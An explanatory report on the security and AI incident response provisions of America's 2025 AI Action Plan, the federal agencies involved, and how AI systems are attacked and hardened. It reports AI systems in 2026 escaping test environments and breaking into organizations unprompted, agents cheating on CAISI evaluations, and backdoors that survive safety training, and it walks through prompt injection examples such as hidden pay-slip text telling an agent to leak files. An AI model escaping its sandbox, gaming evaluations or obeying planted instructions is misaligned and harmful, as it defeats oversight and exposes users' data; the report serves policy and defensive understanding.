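# Secure-by-design AI and federal AI incident response in America's 2025 AI Action Plan

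## The plan, the agencies it names and the basic terms

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on July 23, 2025. The plan covers most of what the federal government does about artificial intelligence, from permits for data centers to export controls on chips. On security, the White House recommended that agencies protect the AI systems they rely on against attack and set assurance standards for defense and intelligence uses. Assurance is evidence, from testing and documentation, that a system works as intended and resists attack. The White House also recommended adding AI to the procedures that agencies follow when something goes wrong in a computer system.

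In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test left their test environments and broke into real organizations, though no attacker had directed them to. This raised the question of whether the plan's language on incidents covers AI systems that fail or act on their own, or only attacks by adversaries.

### Where the plan came from and what force it has

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and Section 4 gave a group of White House officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving that. Three officials signed the resulting plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio,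 acting as national security adviser. The plan is 23 pages long, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a research center at Georgetown University. It followed more than 10,000 public comments. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios.

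Counts of the recommendations differ. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* reports more than 90 federal policy goals, while the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports over 100 directives. The difference probably depends on how each counts a recommendation addressed to several agencies.

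The recommendations fall under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the outline on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page, the infrastructure pillar ends with three security headings, which cover the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (such as power grids, water systems and hospitals), secure-by-design AI, and federal capacity for AI incident response. The only heading that mentions control of AI is in the innovation pillar, where it appears with interpretability and robustness as a subject for research. The House Science Committee explains control there as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control. The White House therefore considered AI that people might fail to control, but placed it under research, separately from incident response.

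The plan is not a statute, and it appropriates no money. CSET describes its key recommendations as proposals limited to the tools that the federal government already has. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*, a news report from the week of publication, found no new spending for the security work. As usual, officials must apply the executive order behind the plan within existing law and the money that Congress provides, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. The recommendations rest on the President's authority over the people who run the agencies. An agency can ignore one without breaking the law, but it risks trouble with the White House.

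On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three further executive orders that turned parts of it into firm instructions. They covered data center permits, exports of American AI, and what the administration called "woke AI" in government purchasing. He signed no such order for secure design or incident response. Akin Gump reported that Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, which would have meant July 2026 at the latest.

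### The agencies

The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, decides what AI the armed forces buy and use, and can order its components to follow its rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and issues standards they must meet.

The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, most of which private companies own. It works largely through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has lost staff since the start of 2025. The department can issue binding directives on network security to civilian federal agencies, and CISA manages the directives. CISA mostly offers private companies advice and help.

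The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidelines that companies adopt by choice. These include its AI Risk Management Framework, a method for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a smaller body within NIST, tests advanced AI models.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and other national security systems from interception. In October 2026, the NSA announced that its AI security center had joined CISA, NIST's center and others in issuing guidance on AI agents that act outside their users' intent (NSA, 2026).

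Defense, ODNI and Homeland Security can each bind some federal users of AI, but they have very little power to compel anyone outside the government. The plan gave none of them new legal power over the companies that build the models.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, weeks before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and dropped "safety" from its name. It stayed inside NIST, according to a NIST staff notice (2025), and became industry's main government contact for AI testing.

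According to the House Science Committee, Lutnick gave the center six tasks. Besides serving as that contact, it was to evaluate AI capabilities that threaten national security, compare American systems with those of adversaries, coordinate testing with other agencies, sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, and help NIST write guidelines.

By October 2026 it had been renamed, and its new name is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page has much the same list of tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". The list does not include responding to incidents or any power to make a company submit a model for testing. The center's evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

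Who runs the center has also become less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him from about April 2026. According to the report, three of the center's senior officials were to move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross.

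The term "super intelligence" comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order most likely explains the center's latest name.

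In the federal order, "superintelligence" means artificial intelligence, whereas AI companies generally use the word for a hypothetical machine that surpasses human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to title 15 of the US Code, section 9401(3). That section defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Executive Order 14179 relied on the same section in January 2025. A federal document about "SI" from October 2026 therefore concerns the same technology as the plan, unless its writers define the term differently. The definition may change, because Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose one to Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

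Agencies have made the switch unevenly. NIST changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day of the order. In early December, Giella still found both terms mixed on State and Energy department pages, and CAISSI's page lists one of its own model assessments under the name CAISI.

### The security terms

Computer security specialists try to protect three properties of data and systems. Confidentiality means information reaches only people entitled to it. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered the data or the workings of a system. Availability means the system works when people need it.

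Suppose a federal benefits office uses an AI system to read claims and supporting documents. If an outsider gets the system to reveal a claimant's medical file, confidentiality is lost. If someone tampers with the system's training examples so that it approves a certain kind of false claim, integrity is lost. If a flood of junk requests stops the system from working for a day, availability is lost.

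A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to such a loss; an incident is an event in which harm occurs or is under way. If the benefits system cannot reliably tell a claimant's document from an operator's instruction, it has a vulnerability, which may cause no harm for years. If somebody exploits it and medical files leak, the office has an incident. Engineers can repair a vulnerability on a schedule, whereas responders to an incident have to act at once, often without knowing what has happened.

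An adversarial input exploits this weakness. It is data that an attacker has crafted to make an AI system misbehave or reveal information. For example, an attacker might upload a pay slip containing an instruction to attach the last ten claimants' files to the system's reply, written in white text on a white background so that a clerk would not see it. The attacker can do this through the same upload form as everyone else, without a conventional break-in.

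The amount of damage depends on what the system can do. A system that only writes summaries can leak or distort what it reads. An AI agent can do more damage because it pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. NIST describes agents as systems that can automate complex tasks on behalf of users. In the benefits office, an agent might open the claimant's record, request a missing form by email, run a program to check the figures and schedule the payment before a person looks at the case.

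Agents also make it easier to see how harm can occur without an attacker. Suppose the agent chooses to delete duplicate records as the quickest way to clear a backlog, and deletes thousands that were not duplicates. The office has lost integrity and availability, as it would have if a criminal had deleted the records, because the three properties concern the state of the system and its data, whatever the cause. But procedures for handling incidents may well have been written on the assumption that there is an intruder to find and expel.

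Incident response is the organized work of dealing with such events, and it starts before anything has happened. In the case of the white text, it might go like this:

- Preparation: the office keeps logs of what the system reads and does, and decides in advance who may switch it off.
- Detection: a clerk notices strangers' files attached to a reply, checks the logs, and alerts the security staff, who judge how serious the matter is and who should handle it.
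- Containment: the staff cut the system off from email and from the claimants' records, but preserve the logs.
- Recovery: engineers close the weakness, check that the data are sound and bring the system back into service.
- Reporting: the office informs the authorities and the people whose files got out.

Agencies divide the stages slightly differently. The NSA lists preparing, detecting, responding and recovering in one place, and in another lists triage, the sorting of incidents by urgency, as a separate step. A playbook is a written procedure that tells responders what to do at each stage. CISA publishes playbooks for civilian federal agencies, and in the plan the White House recommended changing them to account for AI.

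### Secure by design before the plan

Incident response deals with failures after they happen. "Secure by design" aims to reduce their number by building protection against attack into a product from the start, so that users do not have to add it later. A small example is giving every router a different password, rather than shipping them all with the password "admin" and relying on customers, the people least likely to change it, to do so.

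Before the plan, CISA ran a voluntary campaign under the Biden administration to persuade technology companies, including AI companies, to adopt secure-by-design principles. CyberScoop reports that some observers praised CISA for bringing the industry together around shared security principles, while others saw little more than a "pinky promise" that companies offered in place of regulation. The two views are compatible, since agreed principles give buyers something to ask for even though CISA could not make companies keep their commitments.

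The White House adopted both the phrase "secure by design" and the voluntary approach toward private industry. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the plan's greater attention to the security of AI systems but called the plan as a whole "highly unbalanced" in favor of promoting the technology. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, objected that the plan had pillars for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy but none for security and trust, which he called "a fundamental blind spot".

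## What the plan says about secure design and incident response

The three security passages fill about a page and a half at the end of the infrastructure pillar. In each, the White House describes a problem in a paragraph or two and then lists "Recommended Policy Actions", with eight across the three passages. The descriptions are broader than the actions, so agencies could carry out all eight without addressing a good part of the problems.

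### Critical infrastructure

"Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity" begins by observing that AI systems are getting better at writing software, which makes them more useful to both attackers and defenders. Many owners of critical infrastructure have little money for defense, and the White House recommends AI tools to help them keep up. But it acknowledges that the use of AI also "exposes those AI systems to adversarial threats," so a utility that installs an AI tool gives attackers another target.

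It then sets the only broad standard in the three passages, which is that "all use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications" should involve systems that are secure by design, robust and resilient. "Robust" presumably means that a system gives sound answers even when its inputs are unusual or hostile, and "resilient" that it keeps working, or recovers quickly, after something goes wrong. The systems should also be equipped to detect "performance shifts" and warn of possible attacks.

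For example, a water utility might use AI to set its chlorine dose. To meet the standard, its engineers would record how closely the doses match laboratory measurements in normal operation, and set an alarm for when the match gets worse. They would also watch for signs of the two attacks that the White House names. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters an input so that the system misreads it. A failing sensor or muddy river water after a storm could trip the first alarm as easily as an attacker could, so this part of the standard would also help against ordinary malfunctions, although it comes under a heading about cybersecurity.

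The standard has little force. The White House wrote "should" rather than "must", named nobody to check compliance, and attached no action that would turn the standard into a rule. CyberScoop noted that the White House had not explained which systems count as safety-critical or as homeland security applications, or how a poor utility would pay for AI defenses and maintain them. Read literally, the standard covers private hospitals and power companies, but it imposes no legal duty on them. The law firm Wiley quoted it for clients in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation* (2025), but could only advise industry to watch for future agency actions.

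The three actions under this heading concern information and advice. Homeland Security is to lead the creation of an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Companies use ISACs to exchange warnings about threats and ways to deal with them. Tews (2025), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, compares the proposed center with existing ones in energy, finance and transportation. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first that does not belong to a particular sector. Crossing sectors makes sense because a bank and a hospital may run the same AI model and so have the same weakness.

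Homeland Security is also to "issue and maintain" guidance for companies on fixing AI-specific vulnerabilities and responding to threats. Finally, federal agencies are to use existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate". The White House named no agency to lead this and did not say when sharing would be inappropriate.

CISA (2025) had set up one such channel six months before the plan, in the last days of the Biden administration, by publishing a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, how that information is protected, and what CISA does with it. This playbook is separate from the federal response playbooks that the White House wanted CISA to change.

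### Secure design for the government's own systems

In "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications", the White House says the government has a responsibility to ensure that the AI systems it relies on, particularly for national security, are "protected against spurious or malicious inputs". It gives data poisoning and privacy attacks as examples of adversarial inputs that put a system's performance at risk. Privacy attacks fit that description badly because they extract private information, and a system can leak every medical file it holds while still processing claims correctly.

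"Spurious" means false or not genuine. A garbled file or a faulty sensor reading can be spurious even if nobody meant harm, so the phrase appears to include some accidents. But it covers only what goes into a system. In the benefits office example, the agent that deleted thousands of records had received genuine data and a legitimate task, so screening its inputs would not have helped.

Both recommended actions concern defense and intelligence. The Defense Department, with NIST and ODNI, is to "continue to refine" its frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible AI and generative AI. ODNI, after consulting Defense and CAISI, is to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies under Intelligence Community Directive 505, which covers AI. ODNI can set standards only for those agencies, though Tews expected this one to set "government-wide baselines".

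The plan therefore includes no secure-design action for civilian agencies. The benefits office relies on its AI system and so falls under the responsibility the White House described, but neither action would require anyone to secure that system.

### Incident response

The White House opens "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" by calling for planning so that, "if systems fail", the damage to critical services and infrastructure is small and the response is "imminent", by which it presumably meant immediate. It does not define an AI incident, and the paragraph does not mention an attacker, so the wording could cover accidental failures. However, the actions it recommends rely mostly on people and procedures that normally deal with cyberattacks.

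The White House wanted agencies to work AI into "existing incident response doctrine" for both the public and private sectors. It did not ask for a new response organization. Updating existing doctrine is quicker than building something new, and in an emergency responders would be using procedures they already know.

Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams' standards, methods and equipment take account of AI. The plan's example of equipment is "fly-away kits", which are portable sets of tools that a team takes to the site of an incident. For an incident involving AI, a kit would probably need tools for preserving a model and the records of what it did, as well as the usual tools for copying disks.

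The playbook action is the most specific of the eight. The plan says CISA's Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks should include "considerations for AI systems". They should also require each agency's chief information security officer, who runs its computer security, to consult the agency's chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. Agencies should then update their own playbooks to match.

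The benefits office example shows why consultation might help. When a reply includes strangers' files, the security officer can disconnect the AI system within minutes, but the chief AI officer is more likely to know which records the system can reach and which services will stop without it. The privacy official can work out whom to notify, and CAISI may recognize the weakness from its own tests of models. But consultation takes time, and the White House did not specify when it should happen. CSET interpreted the plan as calling for consultation during an incident. The White House also did not give CAISI a response team or require it to answer requests for consultation.

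The remaining action is for Defense, Homeland Security and ODNI to "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" as they carry out the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025). Trump signed that order on June 6, nearly seven weeks before the plan came out. It gave the heads of the same three organizations until November 1, 2025, to bring AI vulnerabilities and compromises into their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. They were to do this through incident tracking, response and reporting, and by sharing "indicators of compromise", traces that suggest an intruder has been in a system.

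So the action with the mildest verb of the eight is tied to a binding instruction with a date. But the order refers to compromises and their indicators, which suggests that it covers attacks rather than malfunctions. It also exempts national security systems from the relevant section, though these are the systems for which the White House most wanted secure AI.

### How strong the eight actions are

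The table lists the actions in the order in which they appear in the plan.

| Product | Lead agency | Verb and its strength | Deadline | Binds anyone outside government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, a center for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security | "Establish": strong | None | No |
| Guidance for companies on AI vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | "Issue and maintain": strong | None | No, it is advice |
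| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities with companies | None named | "Ensure": strong, but only "as appropriate" | None | No |
| Revised Defense frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for AI | Defense | "Continue to refine": weak | None | No |
| Intelligence community standard on AI assurance | ODNI | "Publish": strong | None | No, only intelligence agencies |
| Standards, methods and equipment for response teams that include AI | NIST, including CAISI | "Partner": moderate | None | No, companies adopt NIST standards by choice |
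| Response playbooks that include AI | None named; the playbooks are CISA's | "Modify": strong | None | No, only civilian federal agencies |
| Wider sharing of AI vulnerability information | Defense, Homeland Security and ODNI | "Encourage": weak | None in the plan; November 1, 2025, for related work under the June order | No |

The plan's verbs differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether an agency had done what it was asked. "Establish", "issue", "publish" and "modify" are fairly easy to check, because an outsider can look for a center or a document. "Continue to refine" is the easiest to satisfy, since the Defense Department was already refining its toolkits and any later edition would count. "Encourage" is almost as easy to satisfy.

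The plan lists even the actions with strong verbs as "Recommended", and journalists reported them differently. The playbook action begins with "Modify", and CyberScoop kept that verb, reporting that CISA "will modify" its guidance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House "encourages" CISA to update it, which is closer to the legal position.

The lack of deadlines makes delay hard to identify. Kratsios's expectation of six to twelve months applied to the plan as a whole, and no agency had to treat it as a due date.

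None of the eight binds a company. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the whole *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to the government. Companies that sell AI to the government could still be affected if Defense or the intelligence agencies wrote their standards into contracts. The White House did not ask for this in the security passages, but elsewhere in the plan it called for procurement guidelines under which agencies would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

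In an even firmer example, from the biosecurity passage, the White House recommended requiring federally funded research institutions to get synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It wanted enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House thus chose to keep AI security voluntary, since it was willing to recommend requirements where it considered the danger great enough or the opposition small enough.

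### Unpredictable behavior as a research problem

The plan's clearest acknowledgment that AI can go wrong without an attacker is in the innovation pillar, ten pages before the incident passage. Under "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the White House wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which can make it "hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system".

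Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within the limits that people set, and robustness research for ways to keep it reliable under difficult conditions. The White House recommended three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, should lead a development program in all three fields with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
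- The government should give the fields priority in its next strategic plan for AI research.
- Several agencies and academic partners should organize a hackathon, in which outside experts would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, transparency, effectiveness and "use control".

The plan justifies all this by saying that unpredictability makes advanced AI difficult to use in defense and in other work "where lives are at stake". The White House treats unpredictability as an obstacle to adoption, but it is also a problem for incident responders. If engineers cannot explain why a model produced an output, they may be unable to tell whether an attacker caused it, and someone writing a playbook cannot easily list the failures to prepare for. Yet none of the research actions names CISA, and none of the incident response actions mentions control or interpretability.

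The White House's introduction to the plan also called for the country to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". None of the eight security actions makes anyone responsible for monitoring AI risks in general. The closest provision is in the international pillar, which directs CAISI to lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks, such as their use in cyberattacks or in building weapons.

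In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers praised the research passage. He argued that national security agencies should not be passive consumers of AI, because their demand could push developers toward systems that people can interpret and control. This is plausible for agencies with large budgets if they are willing to reject systems that fall short.

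### First reactions

Most security specialists who commented in July 2025 welcomed the provisions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, wrote that the White House had established cybersecurity as "a foundational priority" and pointed to security measures in all three pillars. It added that the outcome would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". Security does appear throughout the plan, but this is weak evidence of priority because the actions have no money or deadlines attached.

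The three executive orders that accompanied the plan all promoted American AI. In the collected reactions of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank's Jenny Marron asked whether the plan's security parts would get orders too. Without such orders, she expected agencies with reduced budgets and staff to make tradeoffs that could put the security work at risk. Cybersecurity Dive raised the same concern about layoffs at CISA and the loss of AI and cybersecurity researchers at NIST.

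The incident response passage drew particular approval. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) liked it because preparation makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation". Janet Egan of CNAS compared AI with nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. She argued that public trust in AI was already fragile and that a large incident could stall the industry, so even an administration focused on rapid adoption would have reason to prepare for one.

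Egan's colleague Morgan Peirce thought the actions too modest, calling them "welcome but insufficient" for a cyber emergency involving AI. She complained that partnerships between government and industry mostly exchange information, when they should plan and train together in advance. She wanted joint playbooks and regular exercises with AI scenarios, so that federal teams could work smoothly with companies during an attack. Her criticism seems fair, since three of the eight actions are about sharing information and none calls for an exercise.

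Christopher Covino of IAPS called the incident actions "a strong start" but saw nothing in them for an incident that hits several sectors of the economy at once. He proposed an AI equivalent of the Unified Coordination Group, which the government can form to coordinate agencies' responses to major cyberattacks. Under the plan, a security officer would know whom to consult within an agency, but no agreed body would direct a response across the government.

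Commentators also differed on what kind of incident the White House meant, though CyberScoop, Cybersecurity Dive and CSET all took it to involve an attack on a computer system. CyberScoop said the passage was about "active cyber incidents involving AI systems", and Cybersecurity Dive wrote of incidents involving AI vulnerabilities. CSET's summary places AI incident response in existing "cybersecurity doctrine", although the White House wrote "incident response doctrine".

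Bullock, by contrast, wrote of an "AI emergency". Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, referred to preparing for "AI failures before they happen". Tews wanted services to continue when AI systems are "degraded, misused, or manipulated". Of these, only degradation can happen without anyone doing something wrong. None of these writers discussed the difference at any length.

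Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS came closest to anticipating the events of the following summer. They argued that the White House's focus on a race with China played down a danger to both countries, "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two governments could, for example, agree to preserve features that make existing systems easier to control, such as models writing out their reasoning in ordinary language.

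## How AI systems are attacked and how they can be hardened

The White House named data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks in the plan's security passages. All three come from adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers exploit the way AI systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report published four months before the plan, set out a standard vocabulary for the field. It leaves conventional break-ins, such as hacking the server that a model runs on, to ordinary cybersecurity, and it excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. An agency that used this taxonomy as its list of what can go wrong would therefore have no entry for the AI agent that deleted thousands of genuine records.

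The table covers the main attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What fails | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Control of some of the training data | Integrity or availability, sometimes confidentiality | Training |
| Supply-chain compromise | Control of a model, dataset or component that others build on | Any of the three | Before the user receives the system |
| Adversarial examples | The ability to alter an input | Integrity | Use |
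| Privacy attacks | Usually just the ability to ask the system questions | Confidentiality | Use |
| Model theft | The ability to ask many questions, or a conventional break-in | Confidentiality | Mostly use |
| Prompt injection | The ability to write to the system, or to plant text that it will read | Any of the three | Use |

Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth kind of harm, misuse, for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In misuse, an attacker tries to get the system to do something its owner has forbidden, such as giving dangerous instructions. This can happen even while the system's data stays safe and its service runs without interruption.

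### Attacks before a system is in use

The crudest form of data poisoning makes a model worse overall. In 2008, for example, researchers padded spam with words from legitimate emails and trained a spam filter on it, which made the filter block legitimate emails. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a particular word or pattern appears in its input.

AI systems that keep learning after deployment can still be attacked through their training data. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent readings because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could imitate faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal. The water utility that doses chlorine with AI would be vulnerable to this attack if it retrained its alarm on its own readings.

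The training data for large language models is hard to secure because nobody controls all of it. Developers collect text from across the web, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. If the owner of a listed site gives up its domain name, an attacker may be able to buy the name and change what the next developer downloads.

Most agencies do not train large models. They adapt a model that a company has built, sometimes by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). This leaves them open to a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts the model, or something that went into it, before the agency gets it. Researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning and further safety training. Inspecting the model is not much help, because it consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that engineers cannot read like source code. The cryptographer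 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have described backdoors that would be mathematically undetectable, although it is unclear whether these would work in practice.

### Attacks on systems in use

Adversarial examples work because models process inputs differently from people. Researchers have misled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames, and a road sign detector with black and white stickers. The attacker does not need to know how the model works. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 tries to create an adversarial example.

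Real fraudsters have used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that several state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A benefits office that tested its system only against mathematically optimized attacks might not be ready for simple disguises.

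In membership inference, a kind of privacy attack, the attacker uses a system's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if nothing else leaks. For example, if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers, and larger models are more prone to this.

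An attacker can also use a model's answers to build a copy of it. The copy is usually approximate, but it may be good enough for planning other attacks, since methods that work on one model often work on a similar one. An attacker who steals the weights from the developer's servers gets the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as a conventional cybersecurity problem, though it is probably the worst form of model theft for the developer.

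Prompt injection, such as the white text in the pay slip, is the attack that matters most for agents. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system fetches all reach the model as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that someone else's AI system will read, and the victim is often that system's user. The planted text might make the system run a pointless task that ties it up, distort a summary, or forward private emails to the attacker. Researchers have also shown how a malicious email could spread as a worm by making an AI assistant send copies of the email to everyone in the user's address book.

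Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy gave agents less than a page and described security research on them as in its early stages. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. The public can comment until December 18.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

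The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. This was a small attack on availability, and the researchers could measure it by comparing each model's output with and without the phrase.

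One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 came to about 420,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, which was about 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which was about 260 billion. If the attack had required the same share in both models, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest. One person could produce 250 documents in an afternoon, and they would be harder to notice in a dataset than several thousand.

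The study has important limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models, and the researchers could not say whether the pattern continues beyond that size. Making a model produce gibberish is also much easier than making it write insecure code or approve false claims, although the team found a similar pattern in smaller experiments with harmful requests during fine-tuning. The researchers also put the documents into the data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering and would not know how many had survived. The study shows that a large dataset alone is little protection, but it provides less evidence about how often such attacks would succeed.

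### Hardening a system, from its data to its daily use

Since a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model, developers need to know where their training data came from. The publisher of a dataset can compute a cryptographic hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and developers can check it when they download the file. This detects changes made by an attacker who buys an abandoned web address, but not poison that was already there when the publisher computed the hash. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned text in a large collection may be very difficult.

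Developers can also train a model to resist attack. In adversarial training, they add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, which makes the model more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Differential privacy is the most rigorous defense against privacy attacks. Engineers add random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. In the basic definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about any one person.

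More noise makes the results less useful, so organizations often choose a much larger ε. The Census Bureau used 19.61 for a release of 2020 census data, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. The real protection may be far better than this worst case, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the protection with actual attacks.

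Once a system is in use, its owner can limit how many questions each user may ask and how much detail the answers contain. This slows model theft and privacy attacks, though a patient attacker with many accounts can get around the limits. For an agent, limits on what it can access matter more. If the benefits agent can open only the file of the claimant whose case it is handling, hidden text in a pay slip cannot make it attach ten strangers' files.

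Developers can try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around untrusted text, training models to prioritize the operator's instructions, or using a second model to look for planted commands. These defenses all depend on a model judging correctly. A stronger approach is to divide the work so that the model reading untrusted text has no power to act on it.

In the benefits office, one model could read the pay slip but do nothing else except fill in the monthly income field. An ordinary program would check that the field contained a plausible number. A second model, which could schedule payments, would see the number but not the pay slip. An attacker who took over the first model could still enter a false income, but could not obtain anyone's medical file.

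Adversarial testing, or "red teaming", means attacking a system before real attackers do. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), slides from an event that January, CAISI had completed 14 voluntary tests of unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It had also reported vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies, which had fixed all of them. For some of these vulnerabilities, CAISI staff had worked out a full "exploit chain", a series of weaknesses that an attacker could combine. One chain could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode.

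A test shows only how a system handled the attacks the testers thought of, on the day they ran it. Attackers may have more time or better luck, and a later update can change the model. CAISI has also found AI agents using their tools to cheat on its evaluations, so a good score does not always reflect what the evaluation was meant to measure.

The last measure, watching for "performance shifts", is the one the White House mentioned in the plan. It works well against poisoning that degrades a whole model, because standard measures of accuracy fall. Backdoors and attacks on a few chosen cases barely affect average accuracy, so an alarm based on it would probably miss them. To have a chance of noticing them, an agency would need to log what the system reads and does, and have people or programs check the logs. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, using the kind of logic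 behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The common practice is instead to approve a system once, before launch, and review it every few years.

### NIST's checklists

A security officer who has read the taxonomy still has to decide what to do first. At NIST's events, security specialists said they already had a full workload, wanted help setting priorities, and used different terms from AI staff. NIST responded with two sets of documents that build on frameworks they already use.

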